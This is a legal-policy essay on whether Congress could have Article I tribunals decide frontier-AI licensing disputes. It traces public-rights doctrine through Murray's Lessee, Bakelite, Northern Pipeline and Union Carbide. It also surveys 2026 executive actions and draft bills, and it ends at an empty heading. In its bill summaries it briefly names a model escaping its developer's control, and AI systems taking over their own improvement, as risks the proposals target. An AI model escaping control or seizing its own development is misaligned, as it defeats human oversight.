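# Article I Tribunals and the Public-Rights Doctrine as a Basis for Deciding Frontier AI Licenses

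## Courts, tribunals and the question of who may decide

An Article I tribunal is a body that Congress creates to decide legal disputes outside the ordinary federal courts. The name comes from Article I of the US Constitution, which sets out the powers of Congress; Article III deals with the courts and their judges. The US Tax Court is one of these tribunals. So is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets, when it rules on a case against a particular investment adviser. The public-rights doctrine, a part of constitutional law, determines which disputes Congress may send to such a body. Courts have developed it since the 1850s in cases on subjects including taxes, customs duties, immigration and bankruptcy.

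Suppose Congress required a license to train or deploy a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The government would refuse some applications, attach conditions to others and revoke some licenses, and developers would contest those decisions. Federal judges could settle the disputes, and perhaps a specialist tribunal whose members can interpret safety evaluations could too. Whether the Constitution allows such a tribunal depends on rules that developed around quite different permissions and payments.

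### What Article III guarantees

The Constitution created only the Supreme Court and let Congress add lower courts. Congress has since added 13 courts of appeals and 91 district courts, which, with the Supreme Court and a few specialized courts, make up the Article III courts. Judges on these courts hold office "during good Behaviour", which in practice means for life unless Congress removes them by impeachment, and Congress may not cut their pay while they serve. The Congressional Research Service notes that the pay rule also bars indirect cuts, such as a tax aimed at judges alone.

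Article III's protections for judges' tenure and salaries answer a colonial grievance. The Declaration of Independence complained that the King had made judges dependent on his will for their jobs and salaries. In *Stern v. Marshall* (2011), a bankruptcy case, the Supreme Court drew a limit on Congress from that history, reasoning that Article III could not serve its purpose if the other branches could give the judicial power to people without those protections. The limit protects litigants as well as judges. A developer fighting the government over a valuable license has an interest in a decision-maker whom the government cannot dismiss.

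Article III also limits its courts to "cases" and "controversies", so they cannot give advisory opinions. Congress can avoid that limit by using an Article I tribunal. In 1982 it turned the old Court of Claims into an Article I body, partly so that the new body could write advisory reports on bills to compensate particular people. A developer could not simply ask a federal court whether a planned model would need a license, but Congress could probably let a tribunal answer.

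### Tribunals outside Article III

Congress has never followed the literal reading of Article III, under which a judge with life tenure would decide every case under federal law. The first Congress left disputes over military pensions and customs to the executive branch. *Congressional Power, Public Rights, and Non–Article III Adjudication* (Golden and Lee, 2023) cites a 2018 count of about 2,000 administrative law judges and more than 10,000 other agency adjudicators in the federal government. The permanent Article III judgeships listed by the Congressional Research Service total about 850.

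Some Article I tribunals are legislative courts, which are independent, enter their own judgments and can punish people for contempt. Judges of one such court, the Tax Court, serve 15-year terms, and the President can remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Tax Court only decides cases and does not audit taxpayers or write tax regulations.

An agency that adjudicates cases usually has other jobs too. When the SEC brings a case in-house, its enforcement division prosecutes, and either the commissioners or an administrative law judge it employs finds the facts. The SEC's own rules of practice govern the hearing and allow hearsay that a federal court would exclude.

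Many agency decisions look even less like a trial. Asimow (2023), in *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication*, a report for the federal body that studies administrative procedure, sorts agency adjudication into three types. The first follows the formal hearing rules of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The second also includes an evidentiary hearing, but under rules from other sources. In the third, no law requires an evidentiary hearing, and officials decide on the basis of documents, research studies, interviews or inspections. Approvals of new drugs and bank charters are of this third type, so even very high stakes do not guarantee a hearing. A regulator reviewing an application to deploy a model might well work the same way, with the tribunal involved only if the applicant objects.

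Some lawyers keep the term "Article I court" for legislative courts and treat agencies as "adjuncts", or helpers, of the Article III courts that review them. Others call any federal adjudicator outside Article III an Article I tribunal. This broader usage suits a licensing law better, because the public-rights doctrine bears on both legislative courts and agencies.

One reason Congress uses tribunals is expertise. Most federal judges are generalists, who may hear a civil rights case one day and a commercial dispute the next. When Congress set up the forerunner of the Tax Court in 1924, it wanted members with specialized knowledge of an increasingly complex tax system. The same reasoning applies easily to AI, where a dispute may depend on how someone tested a model. Tribunals can also be cheaper and faster than courts, and they leave Congress more control over the people who decide. But practical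 advantages alone cannot justify moving a traditional lawsuit out of the courts, as the Supreme Court majority repeated in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024), which required a jury trial where the SEC sought civil penalties for securities fraud.

### Public rights and private rights

Whether a tribunal outside Article III may decide a dispute depends on the kind of right involved. For example, a veteran who is denied monthly payments for an injured knee by the Department of Veterans Affairs can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which is part of the department, then to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, a legislative court, and then to the Federal Circuit, an Article III court of appeals. No judge with life tenure sees the claim before it reaches the Federal Circuit, and no jury sees it at all. The Constitution permits this because the claim concerns a public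 right. The payment exists only because Congress chose to offer it, and the dispute is between the veteran and the government.

A software company's suit against a customer for breach of contract concerns a private right. English common-law courts were hearing such suits long before 1789, and the claim does not depend on any government program. If the suit enters the federal system, an Article III court must decide it unless the parties agree otherwise. In 1978, Congress let bankruptcy judges with 14-year terms decide, among other things, a bankrupt company's contract claims against outsiders. Four years later, in *Northern Pipeline*, the Supreme Court held that this violated Article III.

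The standard definitions come from *Crowell v. Benson* (1932). A private right concerns "the liability of one individual to another under the law as defined". Public rights arise between the government and people subject to its authority, in connection with the constitutional functions of the executive or legislature. According to the Congressional Research Service, lawyers give two main reasons for treating public rights differently. First, the government cannot be sued without its consent, so it may attach conditions to that consent, including the choice of forum. Second, the political branches once settled many of these matters by themselves, which the Constitution would still have allowed, and giving them to a tribunal is a less drastic step. The first reason fits a claim for money from the Treasury better than a refusal of permission to run a business.

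These definitions do not fully settle which matters involve public rights. A matter does not become one of public right just because the government is a party, and in 2024 the Supreme Court again declined to define the distinction between public and private rights definitively. A license to deploy a model resembles the veteran's payment in that a statute creates it. But unlike a veteran denied a benefit, a developer denied a license is barred from using software that it built with its own money.

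### Why the jury question follows

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law". The phrase excludes admiralty (maritime law) and equity (the separate English system that dealt in remedies such as injunctions). Many modern claims come from statutes passed long after 1791, so courts compare each claim with the old forms of action and give the most weight to the remedy. Money that the government collects to punish or deter is a common-law remedy, while an order to hand back unjust gains is equitable.

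Tribunals normally sit without juries. Under the Supreme Court's 1989 bankruptcy decision in *Granfinanciera, S. A. v. Nordberg*, whether Congress can avoid the jury right by assigning a claim to a tribunal depends on Article III. If the claim concerns a private right, Congress may not give it to a tribunal. An Article III court must hear it, and the parties have a right to a jury whenever the claim is legal rather than equitable. If Congress may properly assign the claim to a tribunal, the Seventh Amendment poses "no independent bar" to a decision without a jury.

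A developer who claims a right to both an Article III judge and a jury is therefore mostly making one argument, that the license is a private right rather than a public one. The two claims do not always succeed together. A dispute over an equitable private right goes to an Article III judge without a jury. And if Congress sent a dispute over a public right to a federal court, the parties might have a jury right that they would have lacked before a tribunal.

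### How a decision normally reaches a court

Most people who lose before an agency can eventually go to an Article III court. Law professor Rachel Bayefsky, quoted in *Rachel Bayefsky on History and Sun Valley Orchards* (Ramsey 2026), explains that agencies usually handle benefit claims in a streamlined way that keeps the claims from clogging the courts, and that courts then review the results with deference.

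For a refused license, agency staff would first decide on the application, which Asimow calls the frontline decision. If the applicant contests the refusal and the law provides for a hearing, an official who took no part in it hears evidence and makes a fresh decision. The head of the agency or a review panel can often reconsider the case. After that the decision is final, and the applicant can go to court. Courts may review denials of licenses and permits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). Review starts in a district court by default, but for certain agencies Congress has provided for review directly in a court of appeals.

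The reviewing court examines the tribunal's decision rather than retrying the case, and how closely it does so depends on the type of question. If the tribunal upheld a refusal because it found that the model had given a tester working instructions for a cyberattack, that would be a finding of fact. The court would ordinarily apply substantial-evidence review, which means accepting the finding if a reasonable mind could reach it on the record. In SEC cases, for example, adequately supported findings are "conclusive" by statute, even when they rest on evidence that a federal court would not admit.

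Suppose instead that the parties disagreed about whether the word "deploy" in the statute covers a company's use of a model by its own staff. That is a question of law, which the court would decide de novo, without deferring to the tribunal. Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, reads the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* as declaring that courts must have the final word on what the law means, even when they review an agency. Other questions fall between fact and law and call for judgment, such as whether a particular safeguard was good enough. For these, the court asks whether the decision was reasonable and whether the agency explained it adequately.

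In a technical field, this division leaves a lot of power with whoever finds the facts. Many license disputes would probably depend on what a model can do and how often its safeguards fail, and an appeal on those points would change the outcome only if the record was weak.

### Out of the courts at first, or for good

Whether Congress could let a specialist body decide if a developer may train or deploy a frontier model is a separate question from how far Congress could keep the courts out of those decisions.

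Congress might have a tribunal hear the evidence in a dispute and rule on it, with an Article III court reviewing the ruling afterwards. The Supreme Court has said that no Article III court need take part in the initial adjudication of public rights, so if a license is a public right, the tribunal's initial role looks fairly secure.

Even if a tribunal may decide a license dispute first, making its decision final, with no appeal to the courts on fact or law, is much harder to defend. Golden and Lee argue that Article III by itself does not require a court's involvement in matters of public right, except presumably to check that the matter really is one. But they point out in *Article III, the Bill of Rights, and Administrative Adjudication* that the Bill of Rights can require an Article III court even in a public-rights case, sometimes on appeal and sometimes from the start. Courts also strongly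 presume that Congress wants agency decisions to be open to review.

For decades after the New Deal, lawyers generally accepted that an appeal to an Article III court was enough to make agency adjudication legitimate, but Golden and Lee say that consensus has collapsed. On November 10, 2026, the Supreme Court heard argument in *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, in which a New Jersey farm is contesting a half-million-dollar fine that the department imposed through its own proceedings. NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026) describes a divided bench and a government lawyer who called a rule sending every civil penalty to an Article III court "the nuclear option". The case was still pending in December 2026. Because it concerns fines, a government loss would not necessarily stop a tribunal from ruling on licenses, though the Court's reasoning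 could apply beyond fines.

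## The decisions a frontier AI licensing law would create

A licensing law would produce several kinds of decisions, and the Constitution may treat them differently. An agency could have clear constitutional authority to deny a company's application but doubtful authority to fine the same company. Anyone drafting the law therefore has to start by listing the decisions the tribunal would make.

### Eight decisions

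A developer would first need a license to train a model. The model would not exist yet, so a dispute over a refusal would be about predictions. The regulator might argue that the model will probably be able to plan cyberattacks, or that the developer cannot protect it from theft once it is trained. Both sides would have to rely on the developer's plans and the record of earlier models.

A license to deploy is a separate decision, made with better evidence because people can test the model by then. The definition of "deploy" matters a great deal. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts a developer's internal use as deployment, on the grounds that a model can become dangerously capable inside the company before any customer sees it.

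The regulator could also grant a license with conditions. It might limit the release to a few customers or require the developer to monitor for attempted cyberattacks. Some developers would accept the license and contest the condition. A condition on what text the model may produce also raises a free-speech problem, unlike a requirement to lock the server room.

The regulator may want to stop a model that is already in use. An emergency suspension takes effect before any hearing, on the evidence the regulator has at the time, and is supposed to be short. Revocation ends the license permanently, and by then the developer may have built a large business on it.

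A fine punishes something the developer has already done. Of the decisions the government would start, a fine is the closest to a common-law suit, and it is the kind of decision at issue in *Sun Valley Orchards*. An order to stop an unlicensed model is more like an injunction. The company that receives it may never have applied for a license because it believes the law does not cover it, perhaps because it measures its computing use differently from the regulator.

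People harmed by a model may also want compensation. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital demands that the developer pay for the damage. The government is not a party to that dispute, and the hospital's claim looks like a private right in *Crowell*'s sense.

That single attack could lead to most of the decisions on the list. The regulator might suspend the license the same day, add conditions or revoke it later, and seek a fine, and the hospital might bring its own claim. These disputes would depend on much the same facts, such as whether the developer's safeguards were working. A drawback of classifying each decision separately is that the developer will have to defend the same facts twice, before different people and possibly with different results, if the tribunal may hear only some of the disputes.

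### How permission works in December 2026

No federal statute requires a license to train or deploy a frontier model. The government instead relies on an executive order, its export-control powers and an unpublished framework.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 instructs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and then design a voluntary framework for developers, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the framework lets a developer ask whether an unreleased model qualifies and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before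 releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer was probably a legal necessity as well as a political choice. According to an analysis on the law and policy site Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a new statute or existing statutory power, and the order relies on neither.

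Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used an existing power. It applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to the two most advanced models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Congress has largely closed the usual route to judicial review of export controls. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of a model called Mythos 5, but the whole public lost access, including Americans, and the models did not return until July 1. Politico reported that officials reached the decision in "a whirlwind series of phone calls" with company executives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

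The next case was GPT-5.6, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On June 26 OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives this chronology and contends that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. The timing fits, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. In an interview for CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. The same story cites two people familiar with the matter who said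 the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models.

The administration finished its framework by the August 1 deadline, an official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). It briefed selected companies a few days later and had no plans to let anyone else see the text, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Some of the contents have leaked. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the testing applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, but not to American open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. Testing is voluntary, but industry executives said that skipping it would be risky, particularly if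 someone raised a safety concern afterwards.

In September the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight. The accord creates no binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

In terms of the eight decisions listed, the government has in effect suspended two models and attached a condition to the release of another, although none of them had a license. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent one person's opinion. But people with different politics agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described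 the executive order as establishing a de facto and involuntary preapproval regime. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in Transformer, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but objected to an "arbitrary, post-hoc system".

The label fairly describes what developers face, but it can mislead a lawyer, because a developer that agrees to an informal request has received no formal refusal to appeal. A developer that wanted to contest its model's designation would also find it hard to do so. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, the record is classified, and the order neither defines a standard for designating a model nor sets a deadline for the government to respond. For a tribunal to be of any use, Congress would first have to require the regulator to make a formal, reviewable decision by a fixed date under a published standard.

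### Who would decide under the bills and blueprints

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation had largely stalled by late November, though that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Current proposals differ considerably on whether a judge is involved before or after the government acts.

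Anthropic's draft bill, which the company pitched confidentially to lawmakers until Politico obtained a copy in October, would have a judge make the initial decision on whether to halt a model. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. If the evaluators found an imminent risk covered by the bill, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell Commerce, which could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model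 escaping its developer's control.

This design avoids the Article III question, since a judge with life tenure would make the decision from the start. It also reverses the usual default of a licensing system, in which a model stays off the market until the government agrees. Under Anthropic's draft, a model could go ahead unless the government persuaded a judge that a catastrophe was close. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The criticism looks sound when the draft is compared with the events of June, when Commerce acted within days on its own authority. That same month, Anthropic had itself called for governments to have the power to block risky deployments (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).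 After safety advocates attacked the bill, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

ARI's blueprint relies on minimum safety standards rather than a license. A regulator, perhaps the Commerce Department, would set the standards, and government examiners would check whether developers met them. In an emergency, senior officials named in the statute could order a developer to stop training a model or withdraw it from use. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the request on a fast schedule, but it would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

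ARI would give the executive much more power over fines. The government would issue penalties for noncompliance and have the final say on whether a developer had met the standards. The blueprint does not explain who would hear a developer's challenge to a penalty, and if the government loses *Sun Valley Orchards*, this would be the part of the plan most vulnerable to legal challenge. ARI also wants development or deployment to halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, so a slow decision-maker could harm a developer as much as a hostile one.

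The proposal closest to an ordinary license comes from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington research organization that published model acts in 2024 and 2025. The later version, *Model Legislation* (2025), provides for a dedicated government office, emergency powers, and permits based on independent private audits. It would also reform civil liability.

The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and barred states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would also let the government stop the deployment of risky models, Bot Mutiny reports. Hashim considers it much stronger than Anthropic's draft. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz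 have been negotiating a separate bill. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups, who want the government to do more of the reviewing, have resisted it.

Some plans are meant to protect against the government as much as against AI. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever it is used. It worries that a president who decides in secret could play favorites, holding back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. A tribunal would do little to prevent this if the president could dictate its rulings.

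Anthropic's chief executive published a broader outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in late November. It proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, the overall pace of frontier development, and "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Amodei rejects a general pause, but a speed limit would still create an unusual kind of dispute, because someone would have to decide whether a company's internal research was moving too fast, possibly before there was a finished model to test. ARI notes that Google and OpenAI have also published blueprints for federal legislation.

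None of these plans, as their authors or the press describe them, includes a legislative court for AI. Where they provide for a judge, they seem to rely on the ordinary courts. A small caseload may be part of the reason. ARI's rules would cover only a handful of developers, so a permanent court might have no cases for much of the year.

### The example statute

The legal rules are easier to test against a specific law, so this section uses an invented one, called the example statute. No one has proposed it, and its numbers are illustrative.

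The example statute covers any model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each completing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total after running continuously for about 116 days. The threshold is ten times the one in ARI's blueprint, which also requires a developer to have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Computing is an imperfect measure of danger because more efficient methods may let smaller training runs match larger ones, as ARI concedes. But the parties can usually establish the number of operations from the developer's records, whereas they could argue for months about whether a model is "highly capable".

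A regulator publishes safety standards and must grant a license to any applicant that meets them. A rejected developer can therefore argue that it met the standards, which would not help if the regulator could refuse for any reason. If the regulator misses a deadline, the law treats the application as refused, so the developer can challenge the refusal instead of waiting.

A five-member licensing tribunal hears disputes. In some cases the developer challenges an action the regulator has already taken, and in others the regulator has to bring a case before any action against the developer can take effect.

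| Decision | Who brings the dispute | Rule in the example statute |
|---|---|---|
| Training license | Developer, after a refusal | The regulator has 60 days to decide |
| Deployment license | Developer, after a refusal | The regulator has 30 days to decide |
| License conditions | Developer | The regulator may attach them to either license |
| Emergency suspension | Developer | The regulator may suspend for 14 days before a hearing |
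| Revocation | Regulator | The tribunal decides after a hearing |
| Fine | Regulator | Up to $10 million for each day of unlicensed operation |
| Order to stop an unlicensed model | Regulator | The tribunal decides after a hearing |
| Compensation | Injured person | The tribunal may order the developer to pay |

Either side may appeal the tribunal's decision within 30 days to the D.C. Circuit, the Article III court of appeals in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies.

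Some of these terms are harsh. A 14-day suspension is more than four times the 72 hours that ARI would allow before the government had to go to court. The maximum daily fine is about 20 times the sum at stake in *Sun Valley Orchards*, and a developer that ran an unlicensed model for a month could owe $300 million.

The example statute also gives the tribunal all eight decisions, but the tribunal may well be unable to keep those on fines and compensation. A more cautious drafter would probably leave the hospital's claim to the ordinary courts from the start. ARI's blueprint suggests a similar approach, since complying with the federal standards would not give a developer immunity from liability under state law.

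## Murray's Lessee, Bakelite and the cases built on them

Whether Congress could give a tribunal any of the eight decisions depends largely on a line of Supreme Court cases that began with a customs collector's debt. Samuel Swartwout collected duties at the port of New York for eight years, until March 1838. That November, Treasury officials audited his accounts and certified that he owed the government $1,374,119.65. The Treasury's solicitor then issued a distress warrant, an order to seize a debtor's property, without suing Swartwout. In June 1839 a federal marshal sold land Swartwout had owned in New Jersey.

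The lawsuit that followed was between private parties. The plaintiffs claimed the same land through a court judgment against Swartwout. Because the Treasury's seizure came before that judgment, the plaintiffs could win only if the warrant was void. They argued that the Treasury officials had exercised judicial power, which Article III reserves for judges with life tenure, and that the sale had taken Swartwout's property without due process.

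In *Murray's Lessee v. Hoboken Land & Improvement Co.* (1856), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. Justice Benjamin Curtis, who wrote the opinion, conceded that the warrant would be void if issuing it was an exercise of judicial power, because Treasury officers could not hold that power. He therefore had to explain why officials who examine evidence, apply the law and take a man's land are not acting as a court.

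### Why the Treasury did not need a judge

Curtis relied mainly on history. As far back as he could trace, English law had given the Crown a summary way to collect debts owed to it, especially by people who handled its revenue. Auditors worked out the balance, and a sheriff collected it. American governments kept the practice. A Massachusetts law of 1786 let the state treasurer order the sale of a delinquent tax collector's property and jail the collector if the sale did not raise enough. Several other states had similar laws, and Congress passed its own in 1798. Curtis concluded that such a familiar procedure was due process when the government used it to recover money from a customs collector. He also warned that Congress could not make a procedure due process "by its mere will".

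In Murray's Lessee, Justice Curtis wrote that an audit is a judicial act only "in an enlarged sense", as is any administrative task that involves finding facts and applying rules to them. The President's decision whether to call out the militia is judicial in the same sense. An official's task therefore does not belong to the courts merely because it requires judgment about law and fact.

Swartwout could still have gone to court. The 1820 act that authorized the warrant let a marshal imprison a debtor if selling the debtor's goods did not raise the money, as *The United States, Appellant v. Joseph Nourse, Complainant* records. But the debtor could ask any federal district judge for an injunction, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in a later stage of the Nourse litigation. Once the debtor gave security for the money, the seizure stopped until the court decided whether the debt was real.

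The plaintiffs argued that because this remedy let a court decide whether Swartwout owed the money, the question must be a judicial one, and the Treasury had no authority to decide it. Curtis replied that the government was immune from suit. Congress could have refused to let Swartwout sue at all, and by allowing a suit it had only waived that immunity.

He then set out the rule that later courts have quoted. Congress cannot take away from the courts a matter that "from its nature, is the subject of a suit at the common law", or of a suit in equity or admiralty. Nor can it give the courts a matter that by nature is unfit for a judge to decide. But there are "matters, involving public rights", which a court is capable of deciding and which Congress may send to the courts or not, "as it may deem proper". His example was claims to land by people living in territory the United States had acquired.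 Congress did not have to allow any lawsuit over those claims, so it could also make an official's findings of fact conclusive.

Lawyers defending an AI licensing tribunal would quote the passage on public rights. A developer's lawyers would point to the preceding pages, where Curtis wrote that "imperative necessity" had forced governments to treat claims for public taxes differently from all others. He could cite centuries of practice for this. There is no comparable tradition of officials stopping a business from using a machine it built for itself.

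### The customs court and the imported resin

Bakelite, the second founding case, also came from customs law. The Tariff Act of 1922 let the President add a duty to imports sold by unfair methods or keep them out of the country. The Tariff Commission held hearings and made findings. An importer that lost could appeal on questions of law to the Court of Customs Appeals, and the record then went to the President, who made the decision.

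The Bakelite Corporation complained to the commission about imports of synthetic phenolic resin, an early plastic. The commission agreed and recommended excluding the goods. When the importers appealed, Bakelite tried to stop the appeal. It argued that the customs court was an Article III court, which can decide only cases and controversies, and that its ruling would only advise the President.

In *Ex parte Bakelite Corp.* (1929), the U.S. Supreme Court let the appeal go ahead. Van Devanter wrote for a unanimous Court that the customs court was a legislative court, so the limit to cases and controversies did not apply to it. Congress could create special tribunals, he wrote, for matters between the government and others that "do not require judicial determination and yet are susceptible of it". How to decide such matters was "completely within congressional control", so Congress could decide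 them itself, delegate the decision to executive officers or assign it to a tribunal.

To classify the customs court, Van Devanter asked whether its work included anything that "inherently or necessarily requires judicial determination". He answered by looking at who had done that work before. Executive officers had long classified imports and set the duty on them, and Congress had at times made the Treasury Secretary's ruling final. He reasoned the same way about money claims against the United States. Before Congress created the Court of Claims in 1855, it had settled many of these claims itself or sent them to the executive departments.

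This test works much better for an old function than for a new one. The federal government has never licensed the training of an AI model, so litigants would have to argue about which older permission such a license resembles. The test is also somewhat circular, because the fact that officials once decided a question counts as evidence that they were allowed to decide it.

*Bakelite* is more directly useful as authority for the advance rulings on planned models that an Article III court could not give.

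### What Glidden took away

In 1933, after Congress had cut judicial pay, the Supreme Court applied Van Devanter's reasoning to the Court of Claims. Judge Thomas Williams had sued over the cut in his own court, the only one open to him, according to the Federal Judicial Center. He lost because the Constitution did not protect the salary of a legislative court's judge. Congress disagreed with the classification and declared the Court of Claims an Article III court in 1953. It did the same in 1958 for the customs court, by then called the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals.

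The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question again in *Glidden Company v. Zdanok* (1962). A Court of Claims judge temporarily assigned to an appeals court had written its opinion in favor of employees suing the Glidden Company over a labor contract. In a companion case, a retired judge of the customs court had presided over an armed-robbery trial in Washington. Glidden and the convicted man both argued that they had been entitled to an Article III judge.

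Justice John Marshall Harlan replied that both petitioners had had an Article III judge. He thought *Bakelite* contained a "crucial non sequitur". Congress's power to use an Article I tribunal for a matter does not mean that it has used one. Justice Curtis had described a choice, which left Congress free to use an Article III court instead. Harlan also doubted some of Van Devanter's history. Van Devanter had cited *Cary v. Curtis* (1845) to show that officials could settle customs disputes with no recourse to the courts, but the Court in that case had carefully avoided saying whether Congress could abolish every right to sue.

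Only two other Justices joined Harlan's opinion. Justice Tom Clark and Chief Justice Earl Warren agreed with the result but refused to overrule *Bakelite*, reasoning that the courts' work had changed and that Congress had since made its intention clear. Two Justices dissented and two took no part. So *Bakelite* is no longer good authority on what kind of court the customs court was, but no majority has rejected its account of Congress's options. Harlan assumed, for the sake of argument, that Congress could have given all the two courts' business to Article I tribunals for final decision.

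### Northern Pipeline and the contract claim

*Bakelite* and *Glidden* both concerned work that Congress could have left with the executive. But in 1978 Congress gave bankruptcy judges contract claims that had always belonged to the courts. Northern Pipeline Construction, which was reorganizing in bankruptcy, used the new law to sue Marathon Pipe Line before a bankruptcy judge.

Six Justices voted against that arrangement in *Northern Pipeline* (1982), but they disagreed on why. Justice William Brennan, writing for four of them, recognized only three exceptions to the rule that Article III judges must decide cases: courts in US territories, courts-martial, and disputes over public rights. A public-rights dispute had to be at least between the government and someone else, and even that might not be enough. Justices William Rehnquist and Sandra Day O'Connor said only that Congress could not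 take a traditional state-law contract suit away from Article III judges without the parties' consent.

Marathon could have appealed to an Article III court, but the Supreme Court still held the law invalid. Under the example statute, then, the appeal to the D.C. Circuit would not cure a ruling by the tribunal on a private right.

### Union Carbide and the price of safety data

Thirteen chemical companies were already challenging the federal pesticide law in court when the Supreme Court decided *Northern Pipeline*, and they promptly added an Article III claim.

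A manufacturer must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit research on its health and environmental effects. To avoid duplicate studies, Congress let a later applicant with a similar product rely on that research if it offered to pay the company that had submitted it. At first, the EPA set the price when the two companies could not agree. Disputes over which data were trade secrets then brought new registrations to "a virtual halt", and in 1978 Congress had private arbitrators set the price instead.

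Either company could demand arbitration after 90 days of failed negotiation. The award bound both companies, and a court could review it only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. An applicant that refused to take part or to pay would lose its registration, and a data owner that refused to take part would lose its right to payment. Stauffer Chemical, one of the thirteen companies, went through an arbitration that took many months and produced 2,700 pages of transcript. It claimed the award was about $50 million too low, but it could not ask a court for more.

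One company's debt to another looks like a private right under the definition in *Crowell*. But in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985), all nine U.S. Supreme Court Justices voted against the companies, although Justice John Paul Stevens did so only because he thought they lacked standing.

O'Connor, writing for five Justices, preferred "practical attention to substance" to formal categories. The right to payment came from the pesticide law rather than from state law, and it was part of a program to protect public health. Congress could have charged later applicants a fee and paid the data owners a subsidy, and neither step would have required a judge. The arbitration system combined the two. It was enforced through the registrations, so no court had to compel an unwilling defendant, and a later applicant accepted arbitration when it applied. The parties could also still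 go to court on some grounds, including constitutional error. O'Connor concluded that Congress may create a right that seems private but is "so closely integrated into a public regulatory scheme" that an agency can resolve disputes over it with limited involvement by Article III courts.

The case would help an AI licensing tribunal mostly because O'Connor took for granted that Congress may "condition issuance of registrations or licenses on compliance with agency procedures". Her remark is not a holding on refused licenses. Nobody in the case disputed that the EPA could decide which pesticides to register, so the Justices never had to say why the Constitution allows this or what a rejected manufacturer could demand.

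The actual holding fits a dispute that the example statute does not mention. Suppose one developer pays for extensive safety tests of an open-weight model, and another developer that has modified the model wants to rely on those tests in its own license application. Congress could probably copy the pesticide scheme and let an arbitrator set the price. The hospital attacked with the help of an AI model differs because it never applied for a license and could bring an ordinary negligence suit even if the licensing law did not exist.

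Brennan agreed with the result, but his separate opinion is less favorable to the government. He pointed out that early public-rights cases typically involved interests that the Constitution was not then thought to protect, so Congress could dispose of them however it liked. By 1985 the Court had recognized that people can have a protected entitlement to a government benefit. Brennan still thought that agencies could decide regulatory disputes. But if he was right about the history, calling a license a public right settles only who may decide, and the developer can still claim a right to a fair procedure.

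### Consent, juries and a stricter test

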